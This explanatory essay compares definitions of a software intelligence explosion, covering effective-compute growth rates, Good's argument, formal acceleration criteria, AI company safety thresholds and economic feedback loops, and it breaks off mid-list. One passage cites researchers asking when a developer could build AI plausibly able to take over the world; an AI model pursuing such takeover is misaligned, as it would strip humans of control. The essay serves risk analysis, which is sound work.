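# What counts as a software intelligence explosion, and why exponential growth in effective compute is not enough

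## Effective compute and the kinds of growth

A software intelligence explosion is a proposed event in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them better at improving it, and progress keeps speeding up without more chips or more human researchers. The idea concerns rates of growth, but it has to mean more than fast progress, because chips and software have both improved quickly for years. Defining it precisely requires a measure of what goes into an AI system and terms for the different ways that quantity can grow.

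### Two sources of progress

Developers can make a better AI model in two ways. One is to use more computing power, or compute. The research group Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It was basically a scaled-up version of GPT-2, which produced mostly incoherent text, but it could hold a conversation and write working computer code. Physical compute is the amount of calculation that the available chips can do. It rises when developers spend more on chips and when chip designers produce better ones.

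The other way is to improve the software. Software here means everything that improves AI other than more or better chips: the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the training data, fine-tuning (extra training that fits a model to a particular job) and the tools that developers build around the model, such as access to a web browser. Many writers call improvements in software "algorithmic progress". In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues that this name is probably a misnomer because most of the improvement may come from better data.

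To put chips and software on one scale, researchers express software gains as savings of compute. Fix a level of ability. If the old software needed 300 units of training compute to reach it and the new software needs 100, software efficiency has tripled. Then

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency.

A developer that doubles its chips and triples its software efficiency has six times the effective compute. It can train a model that would have taken six times its original number of chips under the old software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 made it 700 times faster to train a model that matches GPT-2's pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of its training.

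The formula treats software efficiency as a single number, but efficiency can vary with the scale of training. Ho describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. An efficiency figure that holds for small models may therefore be wrong for large ones.

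### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time. Writers on AI usually give it as a yearly factor, so something that goes from 100 to 250 in a year has grown 2.5×. The same rate can be given as a doubling time, which is 12 × ln 2 / ln F months for a steady yearly factor F. Growth of 2.5× a year means a doubling about every nine months, and growth of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year means a doubling every 3.6 months. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2, spread over seven years, comes to about 2.5× a year.

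Because effective compute is a product, the yearly growth factors multiply, so 3× from chips and 3× from software make 9×. If both factors stay the same from year to year, effective compute grows by the same factor each year.

What happens to the growth rate over time decides what kind of growth it is. The table follows three quantities through three doublings each.

| Kind of growth | Successive doubling times (months) | Equivalent yearly factors | Time to grow eightfold |
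|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-exponential | 6, 7, 8 | 4×, 3.3×, 2.8× | 21 months |
| Exponential | 6, 6, 6 | 4×, 4×, 4× | 18 months |
| Super-exponential | 6, 5, 4 | 4×, 5.3×, 8× | 15 months |

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, which need not be fast, although people often use the word that way. A savings account that pays 2% a year grows exponentially and takes 35 years to double, while the sub-exponential quantity in the table grows eightfold in under two years. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line. Sub-exponential growth bends below the line and super-exponential growth bends above it, though the three are hard to tell apart early on.

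Some super-exponential models contain a finite-time singularity, a definite date at which the quantity would reach infinity. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes five sixths as long as the one before, the doubling times are 6, 5, 4.2, 3.5 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. No real quantity reaches infinity, so the model must stop applying before the singularity. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) deals with this by capping how good software can become. Not all super-exponential growth leads to a singularity. If the nth doubling takes 6/n months, the doubling times (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on) also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no upper limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date.

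### How fast chips and software are improving

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, Epoch AI *Data Insights*, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate was roughly 6×, as buyers rushed for Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant, and a lull between two generations of chips could also explain it.

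Those figures describe sales, which add to the total stock of chips. If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the stock eventually grows at that rate too, but when sales growth slows, growth in the stock slows later. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, newly installed compute in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024, while the stock tripled. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, the stock grew 2.6×, according to Epoch AI figures reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). An older estimate of 3.3× a year, from Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, covers the period since 2022 and so includes the 2023 surge.

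Training compute has grown faster than either. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown roughly 5× a year since 2020 for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Effective compute usually refers to training, so this is the rate to combine with software efficiency. The estimate may be out of date, since Cunningham and colleagues found little data on the training compute of models since 2024, and Ho said in early 2026 that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

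Software efficiency is much harder to estimate. Ho's best guess is that it grows about 10× a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect are lower: 3× for pretraining alone, 3.5× for all of training, and, in one analysis, 1.5× for pretraining at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier.

One common method is to pick a level of ability and track how the training compute of models that reach it falls over time. Few models have both a known training compute and comparable test scores, so one unusual pair can badly distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. That would imply a fivefold gain in a month, or more than 200 million-fold in a year. Ho dismisses such cases as outliers, but is also uneasy about the tenfold guess.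 GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs do not look very different. Better data may explain much of the gap, as may innovations whose benefit grows with scale, but Ho is not convinced that these account for such a large gain. "Several-fold a year" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

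The pace may also have changed during 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports how well the company's models predict a fixed set of data after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Both more chips and better software lower the loss, so the faster fall does not measure software progress, but it is a reason to suspect that efficiency estimates based on older models are now too low.

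In 2025, the usual round number for growth in effective compute was about 10× a year. Forethought used this figure and assumed that compute and software contributed equally to AI progress, which on a logarithmic scale means about 3.2× a year from each. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate of 5× for training compute by Ho's 10× for software would give 50× a year, while using 3× for software would give 15×. These higher figures aren't evidence that growth has accelerated, because they rest partly on new estimates for the same years.

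### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use compute for three purposes: training models, running experiments to test ideas for better models, and inference, which means running finished models for customers or their own staff.

Final training runs use a small part of total compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and development, which includes both experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute and experiments used the other 90%.

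An AI system that does research draws on two of these budgets. It needs inference compute to run and, like a human researcher, experimental compute to test its ideas. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months (cited in Cunningham et al.).

Growth rates also differ between the uses. Jason Li, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6× in a year, while the peak computing power of the chip stock grew 2.6×. Running agents depends heavily on a chip's memory and on how fast chips exchange data, and Nvidia's newer chips improved more in these areas than in raw calculation. The 4.6× figure describes what the hardware could do in principle. When Epoch AI checked its model against a real system,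 one of the leading chips reached about half of the calculated throughput.

Software shows a similar split. Forethought cites an estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The cost efficiency of running a model of given performance has doubled about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins account for some of that improvement.

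The exact rates are uncertain, but physical compute and software efficiency have each grown several-fold a year for years, and this growth did not require AI to take over the research. Effective compute already grows exponentially, or close to it, so an explosion has to mean something more than exponential growth.

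## Competing definitions of an intelligence explosion

### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), an article by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

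The first half of the argument is fairly secure. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines, so if people could design it, it can probably design something better. But an explosion follows only if the improvements are large enough, and come soon enough, for progress to speed up, and the passage doesn't state this premise.

Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs one that scores 110. That machine designs one that scores 115, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine in the series designs a better one, yet none reaches 120. Or suppose each machine is 10% better than its designer, but each redesign takes twice as long as the last. If the first redesign takes a year, the tenth new machine arrives after 1,023 years and is only 2.6 times as good as the original.

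Cunningham and colleagues cite Good's passage as an example of treating automated research as enough for an explosion. They argue that it may not be enough, because ideas may become harder to find or the loop may run short of an input it cannot produce.

Earlier work by John von Neumann has a similar gap. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts how he began to study machines that build other machines in the late 1940s. He thought there was a critical level of complexity. Below it, each machine could only build something simpler than itself, while above it each could build something more complex, and the process could become "explosive". But even if each machine is more complex than the last, each step can take longer than the one before.

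To fill the gap, some later writers define an explosion by where it ends, and others by how fast AI improves or whether the improvement keeps speeding up.

### Machines far beyond humans

On the plainest reading of Good, an intelligence explosion is the event in which machines far surpass human intelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad carefully states a version of this idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) to argue against it. His "singularity hypothesis" holds that the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. This growth will continue until a fundamental break in human history, when human destiny is in the hands of agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One pair of advocates whom Thorstad cites set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Another advocate imagines a machine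 as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

"Accelerating" is ambiguous here. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 adds more at each step, so its absolute growth accelerates, but its relative growth is 100% every time. Thorstad allows both readings, and his final statement of the hypothesis covers "prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth". He also notes that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

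Most advocates mean hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence has doubled after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

The word "sustained" also matters, because many quantities grow rapidly for a time and then level off. Thorstad gives the example of world population. A famous 1960 model extrapolated hyperbolic growth to an infinite population in 2026, but later projections show the population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

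Defining the explosion by its outcome keeps the focus on what made Good's idea important. But "orders of magnitude more intelligent" requires a scale of intelligence, and there is no agreed scale. Thorstad's version is also so demanding that one can reject it and still expect drastic change. If AI went from human level to ten times human level in a month and then stopped, the singularity hypothesis would be false, but that month would still be among the most important in history.

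### Fast and accelerating progress

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define an intelligence explosion as a period of "very rapid and accelerating AI progress" that results in significantly superhuman AI. A software intelligence explosion is one that happens with hardware held constant.

They set no minimum speed for "very rapid", but they think software might double every few days or faster soon after AI takes over all of the research, compared with every few months when they wrote.

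Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, starts from a looser definition: if the feedback loop makes AI progress very fast, the result is an intelligence explosion. They then sort explosions by the loops that drive them:

- In a software explosion, AI improves AI software, and that is enough.
- In an AI-technology explosion, AI also has to design better chips.
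- In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also have to build more chips, which includes building the factories and mining the raw materials.

This second account is less clear about whether an explosion must accelerate. The summary describes a software explosion as "rapid and accelerating", but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill later write that one "might well accelerate over time" and put the chance at about 50%. The chance would be 100% if acceleration were part of the definition, so they seem to use the term for any very fast progress that AI drives, and to treat acceleration as something that makes such progress more likely.

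An example from Eth and Davidson shows how the two readings differ. Suppose software doubles in the first month after full automation, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Progress slows from the start, yet software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. They call this a "fizzle", but someone using the looser definition could reasonably call it an explosion.

### A growth rate that keeps rising

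Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, drops the requirement of speed and makes acceleration precise. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds the number of human researchers and the amount of physical compute fixed. Write A for the level of AI technology and g for its growth rate. A software intelligence explosion occurs if

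lim inf (as A → ∞) of d ln g / d ln A > 0.

The fraction is an elasticity, the percentage change in the growth rate when technology improves by 1%. The condition is that this elasticity eventually stays above some positive number as technology keeps improving. If it settles at 0.25, for example, the growth rate doubles each time technology becomes 16 times better.

A growth rate does not meet the condition if it rises for a while and then falls, or if it rises towards a ceiling, for example from 50% a year to 55% and then 57.5% but never past 60%.

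The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen use the term "software-only singularity" for much the same thing. They define it roughly as faster-than-exponential growth that comes only from AIs adding to the labour that improves AI software, with the compute for that work held fixed. They distinguish it from a one-time acceleration, in which automation speeds up software progress without setting off an explosive loop. A follow-up in the same discussion adds that the singularity must yield more than 500 times the effective compute that the existing trend would have given, or about five years of algorithmic progress.

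Greenblatt and Mallen often find it more useful to ask whether a developer could build AI that is plausibly able to take over the world without first using AI to expand chip production more than tenfold. This might happen without a software-only singularity, since a one-time acceleration or a single large algorithmic advance might be enough. A software-only singularity might also be too slow to lead to this outcome. Their argument is a good reason to keep definitions based on outcomes separate from those based on acceleration, since each kind of event can happen without the other.

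### Infinity in finite time

Cunningham and colleagues use the strictest definition, reserving "intelligence explosion" for the case in which AI capabilities "go to infinity in finite time". They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute.

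In Cunningham and colleagues' simplest model, acceleration occurs when a 1% rise in the level of technology raises yearly progress by more than 1%. The growth rate is yearly progress divided by the level of technology, so it rises too. Tadepalli uses the same test for acceleration at a single moment but requires it to hold in the long run before calling the process an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the feedback loop will probably change over time, so self-sustaining acceleration can come in spurts, and they think even a temporary spurt would be notable.

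In Tadepalli's model, an explosion and a finite-time singularity always occur together. The reason is easiest to see if the elasticity of the growth rate is a constant ε. The time left until infinity is then 1/(ε × g), where g is the current growth rate. This is finite for any positive ε, however small. The link does not hold for the earlier example of doubling times of 6, 3, 2, 1.5, ... months, because ε shrinks towards zero there.

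This definition can only describe a model, so someone who wanted to say that an explosion had really happened would need a different criterion.

The quantity a definition refers to also matters. Cunningham and colleagues point out that software efficiency could accelerate while capabilities did not, for example if capabilities had a hard ceiling. They define an explosion in terms of capabilities, while Tadepalli uses an abstract level of technology that determines both what AI can do and how cheaply it does it.

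### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies need definitions they can apply to their own models. Several have published safety frameworks, which set out capability levels that call for stronger precautions, and some of those levels concern AI that speeds up AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, has such a threshold with two alternative conditions. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several parts:

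- Anthropic observes or expects AI's aggregate capabilities to improve at double the previous rate.
- The comparison is with both the rate that Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or compute, so that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

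Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3×, for a total of 9×. At double the rate, the total would be 81×, because the yearly factor is squared. Anthropic's earlier wording referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy updates page that readers could have taken this to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 the company clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. The difference is large, since doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress.

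OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has High and Critical levels, and it requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, whatever the plans for release. For AI self-improvement, one indicator of the Critical level is that improvements worth a whole model generation arrive five times as fast as before for several months. On Anthropic's example baseline of 9× a year, a fivefold rate would mean about 59,000× (9⁵) a year.

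*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of this indicator, argues that it comes too late, after about three years' worth of progress has accumulated. The three-year figure is right if "several months" means about seven. The critique also argues that the framework has no working definition of a "generational improvement". The indicator may not last much longer, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

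The levels for machine-learning research in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are meant to mark where a model's research abilities could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". To judge whether a model is near one of these levels, Google tests the model and may also look at how much AI has sped up Google's own research. Google reasons that no other group is likely to put significantly more effort into using its models for research than it does.

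All three companies look at how much faster research or progress has become, which they can at least try to measure from existing records. This comparison can reveal a large speed-up, but by itself it does not show whether the pace will keep rising. Anthropic partly addresses this by including expected further acceleration in its threshold.

### Recursive self-improvement and automated research

Writers often use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) as a synonym for "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues find that people use the term inconsistently. The loosest sense covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could apply to almost every technology in history. A narrow sense, which Favaro and Clark adopted in 2026, covers only a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Other definitions stress feedback or acceleration and do not require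 full automation.

Companies sometimes add an adjective to make the meaning clearer. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). The statement also lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among the company's goals.

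The theoretical literature has an older distinction. Zhang and colleagues credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with defining RSI as self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to just its performance at some task. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy separates three levels:

- Self-modification changes a system's code but need not improve it, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to avoid detection.
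- Weak RSI improves performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns.
- Strong RSI improves the ability to make improvements.

Zhang and colleagues treat RSI as the mechanism and the intelligence explosion as the process it drives. This distinction is sensible if RSI can happen without an explosion. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops yielding gains after a few rounds. Even strong RSI can slow down. Suppose that each generation of AI is 10% better at research than the last, but the next improvement takes 20% more work to find. Each generation then takes about 9% longer than the one before, even though AI keeps getting better at research.

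Full automation of AI research is a separate concept because it describes who does the work. Eth and Davidson use the name ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) for AI that could replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues instead use "automatability" for the point at which AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people after that point, because of regulation or because new technology spreads slowly. Anthropic sets a looser cost limit, allowing its models to be up to five times as expensive as the staff they could replace.

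These conditions on cost matter because AI can be capable of doing all of the research and still contribute little. The first systems to match human researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second of thought. Eth and Davidson calculate that ten million such systems would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

They expect this cost to fall quickly, and they guess that full automation might cut the time in which software efficiency doubles from about six months to a month or two. That would be a one-time jump in speed. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find, which Eth and Davidson illustrate with a toy model. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two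 AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps doubling and no human is involved.

If the second doubling had taken three papers instead of six, the two researchers would have finished in a month and a half, and progress would have sped up. In this model, the loop accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before. This means r is above 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

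In theory, an explosion doesn't require full automation either. In Tadepalli's model, there are always some research tasks that only humans can do, but their share keeps shrinking as technology improves. If the share falls from 10% to 5%, the same people can put twice as much effort into each remaining task. An explosion is possible if the share shrinks fast enough and AI becomes efficient enough at the tasks it has taken over.

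### Five test cases

The definitions differ on cases that have some but not all features of an explosion. The five cases below treat AI ability as a single number. It has grown 2.5× a year until now, except in the century-long case, where growth starts at a much lower rate. The number of chips increases only in the chip-factory case.

- Tenfold speed-up: automation multiplies the growth rate by ten all at once, and it stays at the new level permanently.
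- Steady growth: ability goes on growing 2.5× a year.
- Century-long acceleration: the growth rate starts at 2% a year and takes a hundred years to reach 4%, with an elasticity of 0.25.
- Six-month spurt: ability doubles five times in six months, each time faster than the last, and then stops improving.
- Chip factories: robots build factories that make ever more chips. The first doubling of ability takes nine months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, while software stays the same.

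| Case | Far beyond humans, quickly | Fast and accelerating | Growth rate keeps rising, inputs fixed | Infinite in finite time | Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold speed-up | Yes | Fast, but accelerates only once | No | No | Probably |
| Steady growth | Debatable | No | No | No | No |
| Century-long acceleration | No | Accelerating, but not fast | Yes | Yes, in year 200 | Not for a century |
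| Six-month spurt | Probably not | Yes, while it lasts | No | No | Yes |
| Chip factories | Yes | Yes, but not a software explosion | No | Yes, after three years | No |

The tenfold speed-up is the most awkward case for definitions based on acceleration. Growth of 2.5× a year becomes growth of about 9,500× a year, and a thousandfold gain takes nine months instead of seven and a half years. Yet after the jump, growth is still only exponential. Greenblatt and Mallen call this a "one-time acceleration", and they are right that it could be enough to produce dangerously powerful AI. One reason to keep it separate from an explosion is that the new pace is final, so people could measure it and plan around it, whereas in an accelerating loop the current pace is only a lower limit on future growth. The jump would probably meet Anthropic's threshold, since at the time it would be reasonable, though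 mistaken, to expect further acceleration.

The century-long acceleration exposes the opposite weakness. It meets Tadepalli's condition, and ability even becomes infinite two hundred years after the process begins. But in the first hundred years ability grows only 16-fold, which would take about three years at 2.5× a year. Neither definition includes a time scale. A mathematical condition meant to separate loops that feed themselves from loops that die out does not need one, but "explosion" is a strange word for a process that takes longer than a human lifetime. Eth and Davidson avoid the problem by requiring very rapid progress, though this leaves the boundary vague.

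Steady exponential growth is a difficulty only for definitions based on outcomes, because the other definitions rule it out. At 2.5× a year, ability grows a thousandfold in seven and a half years and a millionfold in fifteen. Whether that is fast enough to count as an explosion depends on what it is compared with, and Thorstad's wording allows exponential growth.

In the six-month spurt, ability grows 32-fold, which is nearly four years of progress at the old rate. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill would probably count this as an explosion, since one of their scenarios is a "limited" software explosion that slows after ability has grown about a thousandfold. Cunningham and colleagues would call it self-sustaining acceleration while it lasted, but not an explosion. For Tadepalli it is a temporary rise in the growth rate. The spurt also falls well short of the 500-fold minimum for a software-only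 singularity. The strict definitions are hard to apply to real cases because software must eventually approach some physical limit, which makes every real acceleration a spurt of some length. Anyone applying Tadepalli's condition to the real world therefore has to say over what range the growth rate must keep rising. The 500-fold minimum sets such a range, though the number is somewhat arbitrary.

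The chip factories would produce an explosion by almost any definition that doesn't hold compute fixed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill would class it as a full-stack explosion. They think a full-stack explosion would probably start more gradually than other kinds, because new factories take years to build. They also expect it to spread power over more countries, since it would need mines, energy and construction as well as chips and algorithms. Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" also excludes this case, because the extra progress comes from compute. Holding compute fixed is a choice about which feedback loop to study, and it implies nothing about whether the other loops matter.

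## How the software loop differs from ordinary economic feedback

Feedback loops are common in any economy. Apple's engineers use Macs to design the next Macs, and a power plant lights its own offices with electricity it generated, which makes its workers more productive. In both cases an output returns as an input, yet nobody expects an explosion of Macs or electricity. A software intelligence explosion requires that intelligence alone yield more intelligence, and enough of it for growth to be faster than exponential. People sometimes leave out "alone" and describe the explosion as a loop in which intelligence yields more intelligence, but Macs yield more Macs in the same sense.

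*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". AI that is better at general tasks may be no better at the research tasks that hold development back, and more research may not produce better AI. A loop's closure, strength and delay help determine whether it could explode.

### Closure, strength and delay

A loop is closed if it can keep growing while every input from outside stays constant. The software loop needs chips and electricity, but it is closed if it can keep growing on a fixed supply of both. The Mac loop isn't closed, because better Macs also depend on better factories at Apple's suppliers and on engineers, whom Macs do not produce.

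Whether a loop is closed depends on where one draws the boundary. Apple is not closed, but the world economy very nearly is, since little except sunlight comes in from outside. The claim that a loop sustains itself therefore means little unless one specifies what the loop includes. For a software intelligence explosion, the loop includes AI software but not chips or human researchers.

A feedback loop builds up a stock, such as software efficiency or the number of machines, and the loop's strength depends on how much more it adds each year once that stock has doubled. If the yearly addition more than doubles, the stock's growth rate rises, and if it less than doubles, the growth rate falls.

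The dividing line is an elasticity of 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes how the stock grows when this elasticity is constant. At 0 it grows linearly, at ½ with the square of time, and at 1 exponentially, while above 1 it reaches infinity in finite time. The feedback from the power plant's lights has an elasticity close to 0, because brighter offices would hardly help anyone build generators faster.

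Delay is the time one trip round the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Even a closed, strong loop can take centuries to matter if each trip is slow. The results for constant elasticities treat the delay as negligible. Ord shows that if the delay never shrinks, the stock cannot reach infinity in finite time, however strong the loop is, because only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period.

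### Multiplying along a path, adding across paths

Most loops have several links, which Cunningham and colleagues draw as arrows, each with its own elasticity. The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it. When several paths lead from a stock back to its own increase, their strengths add up.

In their basic model of AI, software efficiency affects its own improvement in two ways. It has an indirect effect through capabilities, because more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. It also has a direct effect, because past progress can make the next improvement easier, or harder if researchers have already found the easy ones. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capabilities raises yearly improvement by 1.5%. The indirect effect is then 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which is enough for growth to accelerate.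 But if the direct effect is −0.3, the total is 0.9 and growth slows.

The strength of a feedback path is the product of the strengths of its links, which helps explain why feedback is common but explosions are rare. A path with three links of 0.5 has a strength of only 0.125, and a single link of zero reduces the path's strength to zero, whatever the other links are.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of the direct path that are well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Technology in those industries has kept growing steadily only because research effort has kept growing too. For AI, they roughly calculate that the whole loop would sustain acceleration only if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the increase has been about 9% in the period since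 coding agents appeared, but they think it has been rising.

### Why capital accumulation fades

The best-known feedback loop in economics is the accumulation of capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. Capital produces output, people invest part of that output in new capital, and the larger stock produces more. Capital earns about a third of all income (33% in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek 2023). In the standard model, this means output is proportional to capital to the power one third when the workforce and technology are fixed.

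Doubling capital then raises output by only 26%, because twice as many machines have to share the same workers. If people invest a constant share of output, investment also rises by 26%, but it would have to double to keep capital's growth rate from falling. If capital grows by 10% a year at first, it grows by 6.3% a year after one doubling, 4% after two and 2.5% after three. By then capital has grown eightfold, while output has only doubled.

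Wear and tear slows growth further because it rises in proportion to the capital stock. If investment adds 15% to the stock in the first year and 5% wears out each year, the stock stops growing at about 5.2 times its original level. Building machines faster would only make the stock reach that level sooner, without raising it.

Rich economies have kept growing. Trammell and Korinek attribute this to technology that makes each worker more productive, which has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. In a model of capital alone, that technology comes from outside the model, so the feedback loop is neither strong enough nor closed.

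### An economic loop that did accelerate

Economic feedback can also explode, as the growth of world population shows. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Michael Kremer, 1993) models the history of world population since one million BC with two assumptions.

The first assumption is that technology limits population. Better farming feeds more people, and the population grows until income per person falls back to its earlier level. The second assumption is that more people have more ideas. Each person is equally likely to invent something, and an invention takes the same work however many people use it, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Together, the assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. Doubling the population doubles its growth rate and so quadruples the number of people added each year, which means the feedback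 has a strength of 2.

Land stays fixed in this model, as the workforce does in the capital example, but labour is now part of the feedback loop. Unlike machines, ideas also do not have to be divided among their users. Kremer's population estimates, some of which appear below, fit the general pattern.

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
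| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

The simple version of Kremer's model fits the data only loosely. Between 5000 BC and 1960, population rose about 600-fold while its growth rate rose only about 60-fold, so the growth rate rose with roughly the 0.64th power of population. Starting from one million BC gives a power of 0.87, but the ancient figures are very uncertain. A more general version of the model fits better. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, the growth rate rises with about the two-thirds power of population, and the loop's strength is about 1.67, still well above 1.

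A curve that bends upwards could have other causes, so Kremer also compares societies that had no contact with one another. Those that started with more people later grew faster in both technology and population. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the long time series, though there were few isolated societies to compare.

The ordinary economic feedback loop was extremely slow. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, count the doublings of world population since about AD 1, when it was around 200 million. The first doubling took 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

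Then the acceleration stopped. Kremer attributes this to population growth falling as people get richer at high incomes, so that better technology no longer means more people. The effect of technology on population fell to zero or below, which by the product rule was enough to stop the feedback, even if a larger population would still have produced more ideas. The 1960 extrapolation to an infinite population in 2026 could not account for this because it fitted a curve without modeling how technology and population affect each other.

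### Three loops in AI

In Kremer's model, people are both the loop's output and the workforce that drives it. AI that could do research would also play both roles. Forethought distinguishes three types of explosion, each of which depends on a different loop of this kind and would require AI to take over different work.

- The software loop needs AI that can replace the technical staff at AI companies.
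- The chip technology loop, which makes chips better, needs AI that can do the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that TSMC uses.
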